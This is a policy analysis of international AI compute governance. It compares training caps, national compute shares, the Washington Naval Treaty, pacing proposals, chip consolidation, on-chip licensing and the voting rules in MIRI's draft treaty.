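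### Advantages that remain when training is equal

Chips are the leaders' largest remaining advantage, since a training cap limits what a developer may do in one run, not how many chips it may own. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Older estimates count different things. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (groups of linked AI chips) was in the United States and 15% was in China. It also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

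Smuggling makes China's share hard to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China is far behind in making its own chips. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

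If China and the United States had equally good models under a cap, the United States, with 72% of compute against China's 10%, could run about seven copies for every Chinese one, or let each copy do seven times as much computation before it answered. American companies could then automate more work and test more weapons designs. Aarne and Petrie warn that even under a cap on models' measured abilities, a state with more compute could still gain economic and military advantages by deploying its models more widely. Aguirre's speed limit would not prevent this, because it applies to each system and a country with more chips could run more systems.

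Many copies of a model can also do research. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with more compute could use it to run AI assistants that look for better algorithms, which would make its next model stronger without a larger training run. MIRI's research ban is meant to stop this. Aguirre's plan has no such ban, so AI systems could keep helping to build stronger ones under his cap, though his limit on the total computation behind each output would restrict how far a system could build on its own work.

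The same problem exists among companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Much of it belongs to cloud businesses that rent out chips. Epoch AI also finds that the companies training the most advanced models probably use less than half of all AI compute, although their share is growing. With a low cap, thousands of small developers could train models as large as the law allowed, but they would still depend on a few cloud companies for the chips to run those models. Power might then shift from the companies with the best models to those with the most chips.

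Data and customers would matter more if everyone had the same training budget. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees which answers they accept, and can train on their conversations if its terms allow. Skilled staff would also matter more, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. A cap wouldn't move any of them to a poorer country, although a leading company that could no longer train larger models might employ fewer of them.

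Secret methods are different, because inspectors would see the code and data of every run that needed approval under MIRI's draft treaty. If the treaty's technical body published its list of approved techniques, followers would learn which methods the leaders considered worth using. But the draft also has the body share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Korean or French company with a new way to clean data would therefore reveal it to the two countries already ahead. The draft restricts copying and disclosure, but inspectors would still remember what they had read.

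### What the Washington Naval Treaty fixed

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits set below what states already have. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to restrict their battleships, and together had to scrap dozens, which the treaty listed by name. MIRI would require no comparable destruction of existing models.

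The treaty limited ships in two ways. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Each country also had a limit on the total tonnage of its capital ships:

| Country | Total capital-ship tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

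A training cap resembles a naval treaty's limit on the size of each ship. Every country may build ships up to the same size, but the country with the most shipyards can still build the most ships. To copy a treaty's limit on whole fleets, governments would have to cap the total compute in each country and agree on a ratio. Under a ratio based on the compute shares that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, China would get about 0.7 units for every 5 allotted to the United States. China would be unlikely to accept that ratio, and the United States would be unlikely to accept an equal one.

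A treaty that sets a lower limit for the weaker side isn't always worse for it than having no treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty ranked Japan below the United States, but it also kept the United States from using its much larger industry to outbuild Japan. China might similarly prefer a treaty that allowed it three-fifths of US compute to an open contest in which it had a seventh. A training cap alone offers no such protection, because the United States could keep adding chips.

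Rankings are also hard to maintain when the lower-ranked country thinks it deserves better. Japan's navy resented the ratio, and in 1934 the country gave notice that it would leave, so the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Finke writes that by then several parties had broken the agreement in spirit or outright. He still considers it a relative success, and it held back battleship construction for well over a decade. The comparison with AI is loose, since compute is harder to count from a distance than battleships were, and better algorithms make the same amount of compute three times as effective each year.

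### Other ways to guarantee a balance of power

Aarne and Petrie study "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which could let states limit a lead more directly, in a report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An AI chip would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had computed, or refuse to run computations that broke agreed rules. Rivals could check one another's promises without seeing secret code. The proposals are speculative because nobody has yet built a version that rival states would trust.

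One paper distinguishes between two promises that a leading state could make. In a balance-of-power guarantee, one of the two, the state promises not to get too far ahead of the others in AI. The paper lists seven ways to do this, which states could combine.

| Measure | How it would limit a lead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the inputs to training, such as FLOP, data or model size | Nobody gains by training on a larger scale | Better methods still add capability, and more chips mean more automated research |
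| Cap total data center compute | Weakens the advantage of having more AI researchers and workers | States would have to agree on totals, and methods would still improve |
| Cap measured capabilities | Nobody trains a model above an agreed level | Cheaters must not be able to fool the tests, and states with more chips can still run more copies |
| Share the leading models | Lagging states can use what the leader builds | Chips can hardly enforce it without a trusted intermediary |
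| Give each bloc a veto | A lagging bloc can threaten to switch off chips or block a new kind of training run | A veto on particular runs is difficult to build |
| Move frontier development into a joint project | No single state owns the best model | It asks a great deal of governments |
| Limit armed forces to about their present size | A state cannot turn better AI into a larger army | Economies can still diverge, and cyberattacks or persuasion may need no new weapons |

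Most of these measures would help a follower more than a training cap, which is one version of the first. With model sharing, for example, the follower would get the leader's model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leader could send it to the follower's chips in a form that prevented anyone from extracting the weights or removing the safety measures. The follower could use the model in private, and the leader could not take it back. The leader might charge a market price for it, but the follower would still depend on the leader for each new model.

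A veto over computation would give weaker states another kind of bargaining power, though Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. A lagging bloc could narrow the gap by threatening to withhold permission until the leader slowed down or shared its technology. It could equally use the threat to extract concessions unrelated to AI.

The other promise is a sovereignty guarantee, in which the leader keeps its lead but promises not to use it to threaten other states. It might agree not to develop missile defenses good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Aarne and Petrie say leading states would vastly prefer this to a balance-of-power guarantee, because they could keep most of the benefits of getting ahead. But nobody can list in advance all the technologies that might undermine a nuclear deterrent, and checking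 that a state isn't inventing one could mean monitoring its entire research system.

A follower that accepts a sovereignty guarantee may find it hard to renegotiate. Aarne and Petrie argue that by the time an unforeseen weapon appears, the leader could have such a large economic and technological advantage that the follower could not insist on new terms. Followers may therefore demand a balance of power early, while they still have leverage. A leader that expects to win has an incentive to delay until its promise of self-restraint is the only offer available.

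### Slowing every firm by the same share

In 2026 several people in and around the AI industry proposed "pacing", or slowing frontier development without fixing a maximum model size. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of a diplomacy platform on AI safety, wrote in The Korea Times (*AI race needs a brake pedal*) that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had called on industry and government to pace the frontier together.

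*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a method for measuring how much of a company's computing goes to advancing AI capabilities. Larsen also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*. Each company would log every computing job, with the chips, the hours, the user and, depending on the kind of job, the model, code or data involved. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about thirty randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check them.

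In one example, pacing cuts the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers from about 20% to 51%. The company keeps its chips and can earn more from its current models, which makes the plan easier to accept than a ban.

A fixed cap on compute lets a smaller company catch up with the leader, but cutting every company's research compute by the same percentage preserves the leader's relative advantage. Suppose a leading company has ten units of compute and its rival has two. Without a slowdown, each uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, or 6.6 and 1.32 units. If both cut that share to 20%, they use 2 and 0.4 units. Each has cut its research compute by 70%, and the leader still has five times as much as the rival. The leader would also have 5.1 units for serving customers, against the rival's 1.02, and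 better models to sell them. If the slowdown halved the speed of progress, a rival seven months behind would need fourteen months to reach the leader's current position.

Pacing would still reduce the danger that a small lead turns into an overwhelming one, because less compute would go into the research that feeds the loop. It would also take effect earlier than a cap on model size, since a company can do a lot of research in training runs that are each well below the cap. But pacing would favor anyone who stayed outside it. If only the frontier companies slowed down, the next group would catch up with them, and if only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up.

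Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they would start by defining the point at which automated AI research posed severe risks. If companies crossed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

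Two of their five criteria for any policy concern the distribution of power. A policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. If only one company followed Dean and Larsen's method, it would fail the first criterion, because less cautious rivals would keep spending on research and that company would be at a disadvantage. If every company had to follow it, cautious companies would be better protected from that disadvantage, but the largest would keep their position. A low training cap would do more for small developers, but everyone who wanted more capable models would lose much more.

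Fist and colleagues do not have the same concern about the gap between countries. They want to extend the American lead over China to gain time for managing the risks and to give the United States more influence in negotiations. They see some concentration of power in one country as a means to a safer agreement. A Chinese negotiator would see it as the kind of lead that a cap is supposed to prevent.

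Countries behind both the United States and China would gain little from either one's lead. Miailhe in The Korea Times suggests that these "middle powers" pool their researchers and computing budgets to build shared systems and help check everyone else's. He puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%. With that share, Europe could train models at MIRI's limit many times over, but it could not run as many of them as the United States or China could.

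## Moving advanced chips into monitored data centers

Inspectors can enforce a training cap only if they know where the chips are and what they are computing. MIRI's draft treaty would gather AI chips into a limited number of data centers registered with the treaty body and open to its inspectors. Aguirre would leave most chips where they are and build the controls into the hardware. Under either plan, companies would still own their chips, but someone else could turn them off. Governments could begin MIRI's plan much sooner because it relies on inspectors and paperwork, while some of the hardware Aguirre's plan needs has not been built yet.

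### What MIRI's Article V would require

The draft's rules apply to covered chip clusters, which Scher and colleagues define as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone connects them to work on one task. Slow chips can qualify on memory alone. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, so nine chips with 160 gigabytes each would exceed the threshold at any speed.

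Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every covered cluster in its territory, list it and move it into a declared facility. The list would include the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. The government would send the treaty's technical body an updated list at least every 90 days. Inspectors would need to be able to reach the facilities quickly, for example within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. If a country spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to use fewer.

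Before anyone moved a chip, the government would have to give the technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body certified that the chip had been destroyed, and nobody could sell its parts without permission.

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would stay where they are and add cameras and other security, while owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely. The plan does not specify which rule applies between those sizes. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. But cloud customers can switch providers at will, whereas owners under Article V would need the treaty body's approval to move their chips elsewhere.

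The draft's two timetables conflict. The treaty text allows 120 days for every covered cluster. Under an appendix's estimates, governments would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need two years for clusters between 16 and 100. Many governments would therefore be in breach from day 121 even if they did their best, and a rival could accuse whichever of them it chose.

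Small clusters take longer because they are hard to detect. Satellites and power readings can reveal a site with 10,000 H100s, but 24 H100s draw only about 17 kilowatts. To find clusters of that size, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and sting operations. The great majority of chips are in a few large facilities, so the first ten days would cover most of the world's AI compute. The remaining two years of searching would involve far fewer chips, spread among many more owners. Scher and colleagues think the search is still necessary because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

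### Tracking new chips and checking how owners use them

Article VI would have inspectors follow each new AI chip from the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, through packaging, testing and sale, to installation in its declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders.

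Importing chipmaking machines would require the consent of the whole governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join the treaty, build its own chip industry and then leave. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. These powers would tend to preserve the present division between countries that make chips and countries that buy them, since a member without chip factories could not import the machines to equip one unless both Washington and Beijing agreed.

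Article VII covers what the chips do after installation. Inspectors and cameras would watch the facilities continuously, and instruments would measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they were running, and the technical body could rerun some of those jobs to check. It could also limit the speed of the links between chips, because training normally needs much more traffic between them than inference does. With slow enough links, a company could keep serving an old model but could not train a new one. Governments already supervise some private businesses this closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear plant.

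An owner who had broken no rule would still have to power down its chips if the technical body decided that its methods could not provide enough assurance. The methods the body may choose from include remote deactivation by the governing council "if compliance cannot be verified". The burden of proof would therefore fall on owners, even if verification failed because the inspectors' technology was inadequate.

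Sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated checks than other sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might see this as unfair. It would also favor the states with the most secret data centers, which are the states most able to build a dangerous system in one.

### Controls inside the chip

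In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre describes other controls that manufacturers could build into chips, besides the expiring permits that a governor would issue. A chip could report its location and stop working outside approved locations. It could also connect only to chips on a permitted list, so that its owner could not build a larger cluster.

Aguirre expects this route to involve only a handful of companies, with oversight limited to telemetry (automatic readings from the hardware) and no access to a company's data or models. Anyone could inspect the software that collects the readings. A plan like this would be much less intrusive than sending American and Chinese inspectors into a data center.

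The claim about a handful of companies is most plausible for future chips, since so few firms make them. Chips already in use would need an update to their firmware, or built-in software, and Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could choose not to install it. This is one of their reasons for tracking down existing chips. A government could make the update compulsory, but it would then have to check the owners as well as the manufacturers.

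The promise of no access to data or models is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's own cap, which counts every computation that contributed to an output. A meter can record that a chip performed 10^20 operations, but not which model they went into or whether that model learned from another one. Regulators could find this out only if the company explained its records or the chips produced cryptographic proof of what they trained. Aguirre's plan would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates and move to proof later. Until then, regulators would have to trust the companies or look at more than telemetry.

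*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes similar permits, called offline licences. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of FLOP. Once the chip had used its budget, it would shut down or slow severely until the owner obtained a new licence, either online or on a physical medium. The system could therefore cover machines that never connect to the internet. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can unlock after purchase, so a commercial form of this idea works.

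A public authority would issue these licences, whereas in Aguirre's default the chip's seller would. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner had links to a disallowed actor, or if new export controls applied. None of those grounds requires an oversized training run, so an authority with this power could use the licence for trade policy or sanctions as well as AI safety.

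The size of the budget would determine how often owners had to ask for a new licence. Suppose the authority adopted MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and wanted to stop any group of 1,000 H100s from reaching it on one set of licences. It could allow each chip 10^21 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed would use up in about 12 days. For a group of 10,000, the budget would have to be ten times smaller and would last 28 hours. Chips serving customers would use up their budgets just as chips in training do, so ordinary AI services would depend on frequent new licences. If the authority granted these automatically, it would learn little about what the chips were doing.

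### What engineers can build now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the most detailed recent assessment of these tools. It rated 20 of them in April 2026 on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. The ratings are one computer scientist's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead in secret. The table shows the ratings most relevant to consolidation and on-chip controls.

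| Tool | Readiness in April 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of sites | Ready | Takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous |
| Power monitoring | Ready for finding large sites | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation, and nobody has published error rates |
| Software that recognizes training | Ready where the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
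| Registry of chips | Near-term | Secure identification of each chip needs more research |
| Location checks | Near-term in software | Versions that resist tampering need research |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term with cables, speculative inside chips | New training methods need much less traffic |
| Metering of FLOP on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of what a training run computed | Needs research | Present methods are not provably secure |
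| Off-switches and enforced licences | Needs research | Owners can attack the hardware, and states may reject remote control |
| Joint control of training runs by several states | Speculative | No prototype |

Most of the tools at the top of the table support MIRI's plan, and most of those at the bottom support Aguirre's later stages. The location check is an exception, since it is simple enough to be ready early. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply after ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

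Several other tools are at an early stage. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but they were designed to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. The H100 can also produce a signed record of the code it is running, but this system did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs. The engineer James Petrie has designed an off-switch made of tiny security circuits that would be spread throughout a chip and disable part of it when the licence ran out. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that such small circuits could also contain the necessary defenses against attack, and nobody has manufactured one.

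The limits on connections are becoming less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind in which training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models. Ansari adds that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across different continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the same progress weakens the protection from MIRI's slow cables and Aguirre's lists of permitted connections. It also makes several hidden clusters of 16 chips more useful to someone trying to evade the cap.

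Al Ramiah and colleagues say that firmware licensing could be ready within a year, while Ansari says enforced licences are still at the research stage. They assume different opponents. Firmware could restrain a company that wants to save money or avoid paperwork, but it would not stop a state with a specialized laboratory, because current chips are not protected against physical attack by whoever has them.

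Ansari notes that even a state would find it too expensive to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is that a state could secretly build a flaw into a whole production run at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of one chip in a thousand. If a state had altered 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The other 37% of the time, the sample would miss them all, and the state would have enough chips to perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. A larger sample would reduce that risk, but early versions of these controls would still restrain universities and companies more reliably than they would restrain governments with chip factories.

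The estimates of how long the rest would take are also rough. Ansari cites a 2024 report that estimated that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take four more years to spread, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. Ansari also estimates that advanced chip factories may remain few enough for such controls only until some time between 2032 and 2036. Scher and colleagues use the same report but are more hopeful. They expect development to take two to five years, and think engineers could retrofit old chips in another one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

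Scher and colleagues therefore present consolidation as the only currently feasible way to monitor chips, short of destroying them, and say that better hardware could later make it unnecessary. But Article V has no procedure for returning the chips to their owners' premises if that happens, and returning them would require the states on the governing council to give up an arrangement that served them well.

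### Who could turn the chips off

MIRI's draft does not require governments to take ownership of chips. Governments could offer to buy them, and Scher and colleagues note that the United States could seize them through eminent domain if it paid compensation. But a government could control the chips without owning them. With a current list of every site and serial number, it could cut the power, lock the doors or tell operators which customers to drop. Governments can already regulate data centers, but they would first have to find the smaller ones. Article V would require them to do so in advance and keep the list up to date.

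The draft does not say who would run the data centers that house small owners' chips. Cloud companies are the obvious candidates, since they have the space and the staff, and they would gain tenants who could not easily leave. If the state ran them instead, a ministry would become the landlord of every university and startup with a covered cluster.

Consolidating chips is partly meant to prevent breakout, in which one party exceeds the limits before others can stop it. Other states can watch a few large sites more easily than many small ones, and disable them if they have to. But the host government's police would be closer to those sites than anyone else's. If that government left the treaty, its country's chips would already be collected in places it controlled.

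Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards against this, but their draft does not commit members to them. The United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several countries. Members could also keep important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew.

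Licensing gives control over chips to whoever holds the secret keys that sign the licences. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which each chip needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates. This would help the government act against criminals, but would also give it substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. If the country that designed the chips held the keys instead, it could shut down computers abroad. Ansari expects many importing states to reject such an arrangement, since it would give a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, leverage over everyone else's infrastructure.

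A rule based only on location would give a government less room to single people out. Whoever ran the timing servers could decide where chips worked, but could not choose between two users in the same city.

A treaty body that held the keys would not belong to any one country, but a single office could still stop every chip, and its independence would depend on who could appoint and overrule its staff. The body would also have more power than its usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and cannot switch them off remotely.

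If several governments held the keys jointly, the effect would depend on how many signatures a permit needed. If n governments hold keys and a permit needs k signatures, then n − k + 1 of them must refuse in order to stop a chip. With five governments the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop a chip | What a member that wants to cheat can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Sign permits for its own chips |
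| 3 of 5 | 3 | Sign only with two partners |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Nothing without everyone's consent |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the first arrangement as a protection against abuse, because all the major states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. But it wouldn't work against a major state that breaks the cap, because that state could keep licensing itself. If every government has to sign, nobody can cheat in this way, but any one government can shut down the chips that hospitals and banks in all the other countries rely on by refusing. A majority rule is a compromise that works well only if the key holders do not form one bloc.

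With only two key holders, such as the two initial members of MIRI's council, chips could require either one signature or both, with no majority rule in between. The United States and China could each license their own violations if one signature were enough, and could each stop the other's chips if both were required. A third country would usually prefer the one-signature rule, because its chips would stop working only if both powers turned against it.

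Whether chips run or stop by default matters as much as the number of keys. MIRI's council would make decisions by consensus, so an order to deactivate a cluster would need both members. But if chips stopped whenever their licences expired and the council had to agree on each renewal, one member could shut down a cluster by doing nothing. A failure at the office that issued the licences could also shut it down. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of joint control.

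Aarne and Petrie propose other ways to limit the power of key holders. Chips could always allow any computation in a small enough cluster with slow connections, and could permanently allow approved work, such as running a model that evaluators had found safe. Governments could also use the hardware only to verify what a chip had done, without giving anyone a way to turn it off. The owner would always know what the chip was proving and could refuse to share the proof, though other states might then retaliate. This version gives the enforcing coalition the least direct control, but it depends on threats between governments.

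Whoever designs the hardware could have hidden power over it even without an official key. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. As a safeguard, two rival blocs could each build a security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust this arrangement as long as the blocs did not collude.

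### A laboratory with 24 chips

A university laboratory or small firm might own three servers with eight H100s each. At MIRI's price, the servers cost about $750,000. At full speed they perform 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and could reach 10^22 FLOP in five days and 10^24 FLOP in 16 months.

Aguirre's reporting rules would barely affect the laboratory at first. His speed threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s is 42 times what its servers can do, and they would need 13 years to perform the 10^25 FLOP that requires a report. Downloading a large model could put the laboratory's outputs above 10^25 FLOP, because he counts the training behind every output. His plan doesn't settle whether a user who downloads such a model would have to report. If the controls were already in the chips, the laboratory might also need the manufacturer's permission to connect a fourth server.

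Under the "pause button" licence, the chips would stay on campus but stop when their budgets ran out. The authority could safely give a cluster this small a generous budget. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP per chip, the figure for a group of 1,000, the laboratory would have to renew its licence about every 12 days. Before allowing the larger budget, the authority would need to know how many chips were connected, which requires either a reliable list of permitted connections or an inspector. If the servers had no internet connection, someone would have to carry each new licence to them.

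Aarne and Petrie would let small clusters run anything, as a minimum that no government could ever withdraw. Whether 24 H100s counted as small would have to be negotiated. They suggest setting the limit near the amount of compute that malicious actors could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips. The laboratory's servers might be above that limit.

MIRI's draft would affect the laboratory most. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. The laboratory would have to move its servers to a larger declared facility, and its researchers would log in from campus. A hospital with the same equipment would have to process its patient records on machines in someone else's building, or go back to two servers. It could not move the third server across town, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster to escape the rule.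 The government might offer compensation or cheap electricity.

A neighboring laboratory with two servers could keep them, because their 16 H100s are exactly at the limit. It could do two-thirds as much computing without inspectors and could easily evade the rule requiring approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues say the limit might later have to fall, for example to eight H100s, and the neighbor would then have to move its servers too.

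## Who sets the limits and who can veto them

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would jointly set the limit on unregistered chips, and either could veto a change. If the limit were lowered from 16 H100s to eight, the neighboring laboratory would lose one of its two servers. The two governments would also control the training cap and choose the head of the treaty body, and no one could start a training run above 10^22 FLOP without a signature from each. Other drafts give more countries a vote, but the great powers could then be outvoted and might refuse to join. The United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI in 2026, but they have not agreed on any limit on training.

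### The council and the technical body

Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints a Director-General and approves challenge inspections, which are made at short notice at suspected sites. The Coalition Technical Body, run by the Director-General, tracks chips and reviews training runs. Scher and colleagues name the United States and China as the Council's first members. The Council can act only by consensus, so one member's objection blocks a proposal. Either member alone can also veto a decision of the technical body.

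The Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve a second. Because the Council decides by consensus, neither government alone could dismiss a Director-General it distrusted, although it could keep vetoing that person's decisions. If the two governments could not agree on a successor, the post would be empty, and Article III has no provision for an acting head. The Council's members pay the whole regular budget and decide how to split it. Other countries would save money but would have no contributions to use as leverage.

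If waiting for the Council to agree would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that must be registered or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Article III does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing it on day 31. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the technical body's quick decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", so one government could probably cancel the change on the first day.

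Countries outside the Council have no vote on any of this. The Council may invite some of them, of its choosing, to its discussions and show them secret information.

### A Brazilian university asks for permission

Suppose a university in Brazil wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a twentieth of MIRI's ceiling but five times the level above which a run needs approval. At the prices MIRI uses, the run would cost about $50,000, and 16 H100s at full rated speed could finish it in about five weeks.

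Brazil would first send the technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff could examine the data at the site, under rules against copying it. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to be at the facility, check that the code used only approved techniques, and give written approval. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model.

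| Who could stop the run | When | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Technical body | Before it starts | Too little access to the data |
| American inspector | Before it starts | Article IV sets no limit |
| Chinese inspector | Before it starts | Article IV sets no limit |
| Technical body | During the run | Worrying abilities or behavior |

The technical body could create an exception under which its approval of medical work is presumed. Under Scher and colleagues' wording, the work would still need the two inspectors' signatures. The inspectors have no deadline and do not have to explain a refusal.

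If the American inspector refused, Brazil could use the dispute procedure in Article XI. It would notify the United States, the Director-General and the Council. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If Brazil were not satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the Council to adjudicate, and the Council has no deadline either.

The Council could rule for Brazil only if the United States, one of its two members, agreed. Brazil would also have a weak legal case, because Article IV lets either inspector withhold approval. Article XI's remedies do not include an order to approve a run. They are meant to punish or contain violators, through measures such as extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and sanctions.

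Brazil could shrink the run to just under 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what the university wanted, and proceed without permission. It could propose an amendment, which the Council is not obliged to adopt, or complain at the review conference, which the Council must hold every three years. It could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but under Article XV it would have to give up or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

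China and the United States would each need the other's signature for their own runs, so an American inspector who refused Chinese runs for commercial reasons could expect China to refuse American ones. Brazil would have no signature to withhold, and its best protection would be that the two powers want other countries to stay in the agreement. That might prevent systematic abuse, but it probably would not help a single university whose run was delayed while its government negotiated over tariffs.

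### When Washington and Beijing disagree

Suppose after a few years the United States wants to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and China does not. The Council can't act without consensus, so the cap stays at 10^24. The Director-General's emergency power would not help, since it would be hard to argue that keeping the lower cap posed a security risk. Amendments to the text also take effect only when every Council member agrees. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to loosen them.

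The same rule makes it hard to tighten the limits. As algorithms improved, China could propose a lower cap every year and the United States could refuse every year. At MIRI's rate of threefold improvement a year, after about two years and one month a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would be as effective as a run of 10^25 FLOP had been at the start. The United States would have gained the effect of the tenfold increase it wanted without winning a vote to raise the cap.

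The consensus requirement therefore protects the compute limit in the treaty, but its effect on capability depends on the research ban. A deadlock would keep capability constant if the ban worked perfectly, but would favor whichever power wanted stronger models if some banned research continued. The Council would also need consensus to permanently change the ban's scope.

Each government could put pressure on the other through powers unrelated to the disputed number. It could block the budget, the appointment of a new Director-General or challenge inspections, or refuse to sign for training runs. Refusing to sign would have the widest effect, because every run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from both governments' inspectors. If either government withdrew its inspectors' approval, the legal limit for the whole world would fall a hundredfold. The Brazilian university, which is not part of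 the dispute, would have to wait until the two governments settled it.

If a major power ignored the rules in such a dispute, the other members would need a way to find out. The draft is weak here because a challenge inspection requires consensus on the Council. Either power could block an inspection of its own territory, while any other country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the two agreed.

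Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop them. In MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block an inspection with its own vote.

The drafters also expect both powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. Under Article X, each power runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must pass everything it receives or produces to both, unfiltered. This would reduce the damage from a blocked inspection, at least between the two powers. A third country with good evidence of a hidden American data center could report it but could not force an inspection.

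### MIRI's case for two members

Scher and colleagues defend the small council on three grounds. The United States and China lead in AI and would dominate any agreement in practice. The Council can grow, and the drafters expect that states with significant power or leverage over AI development may join it. An agreement is also quicker to change when fewer parties have to consent.

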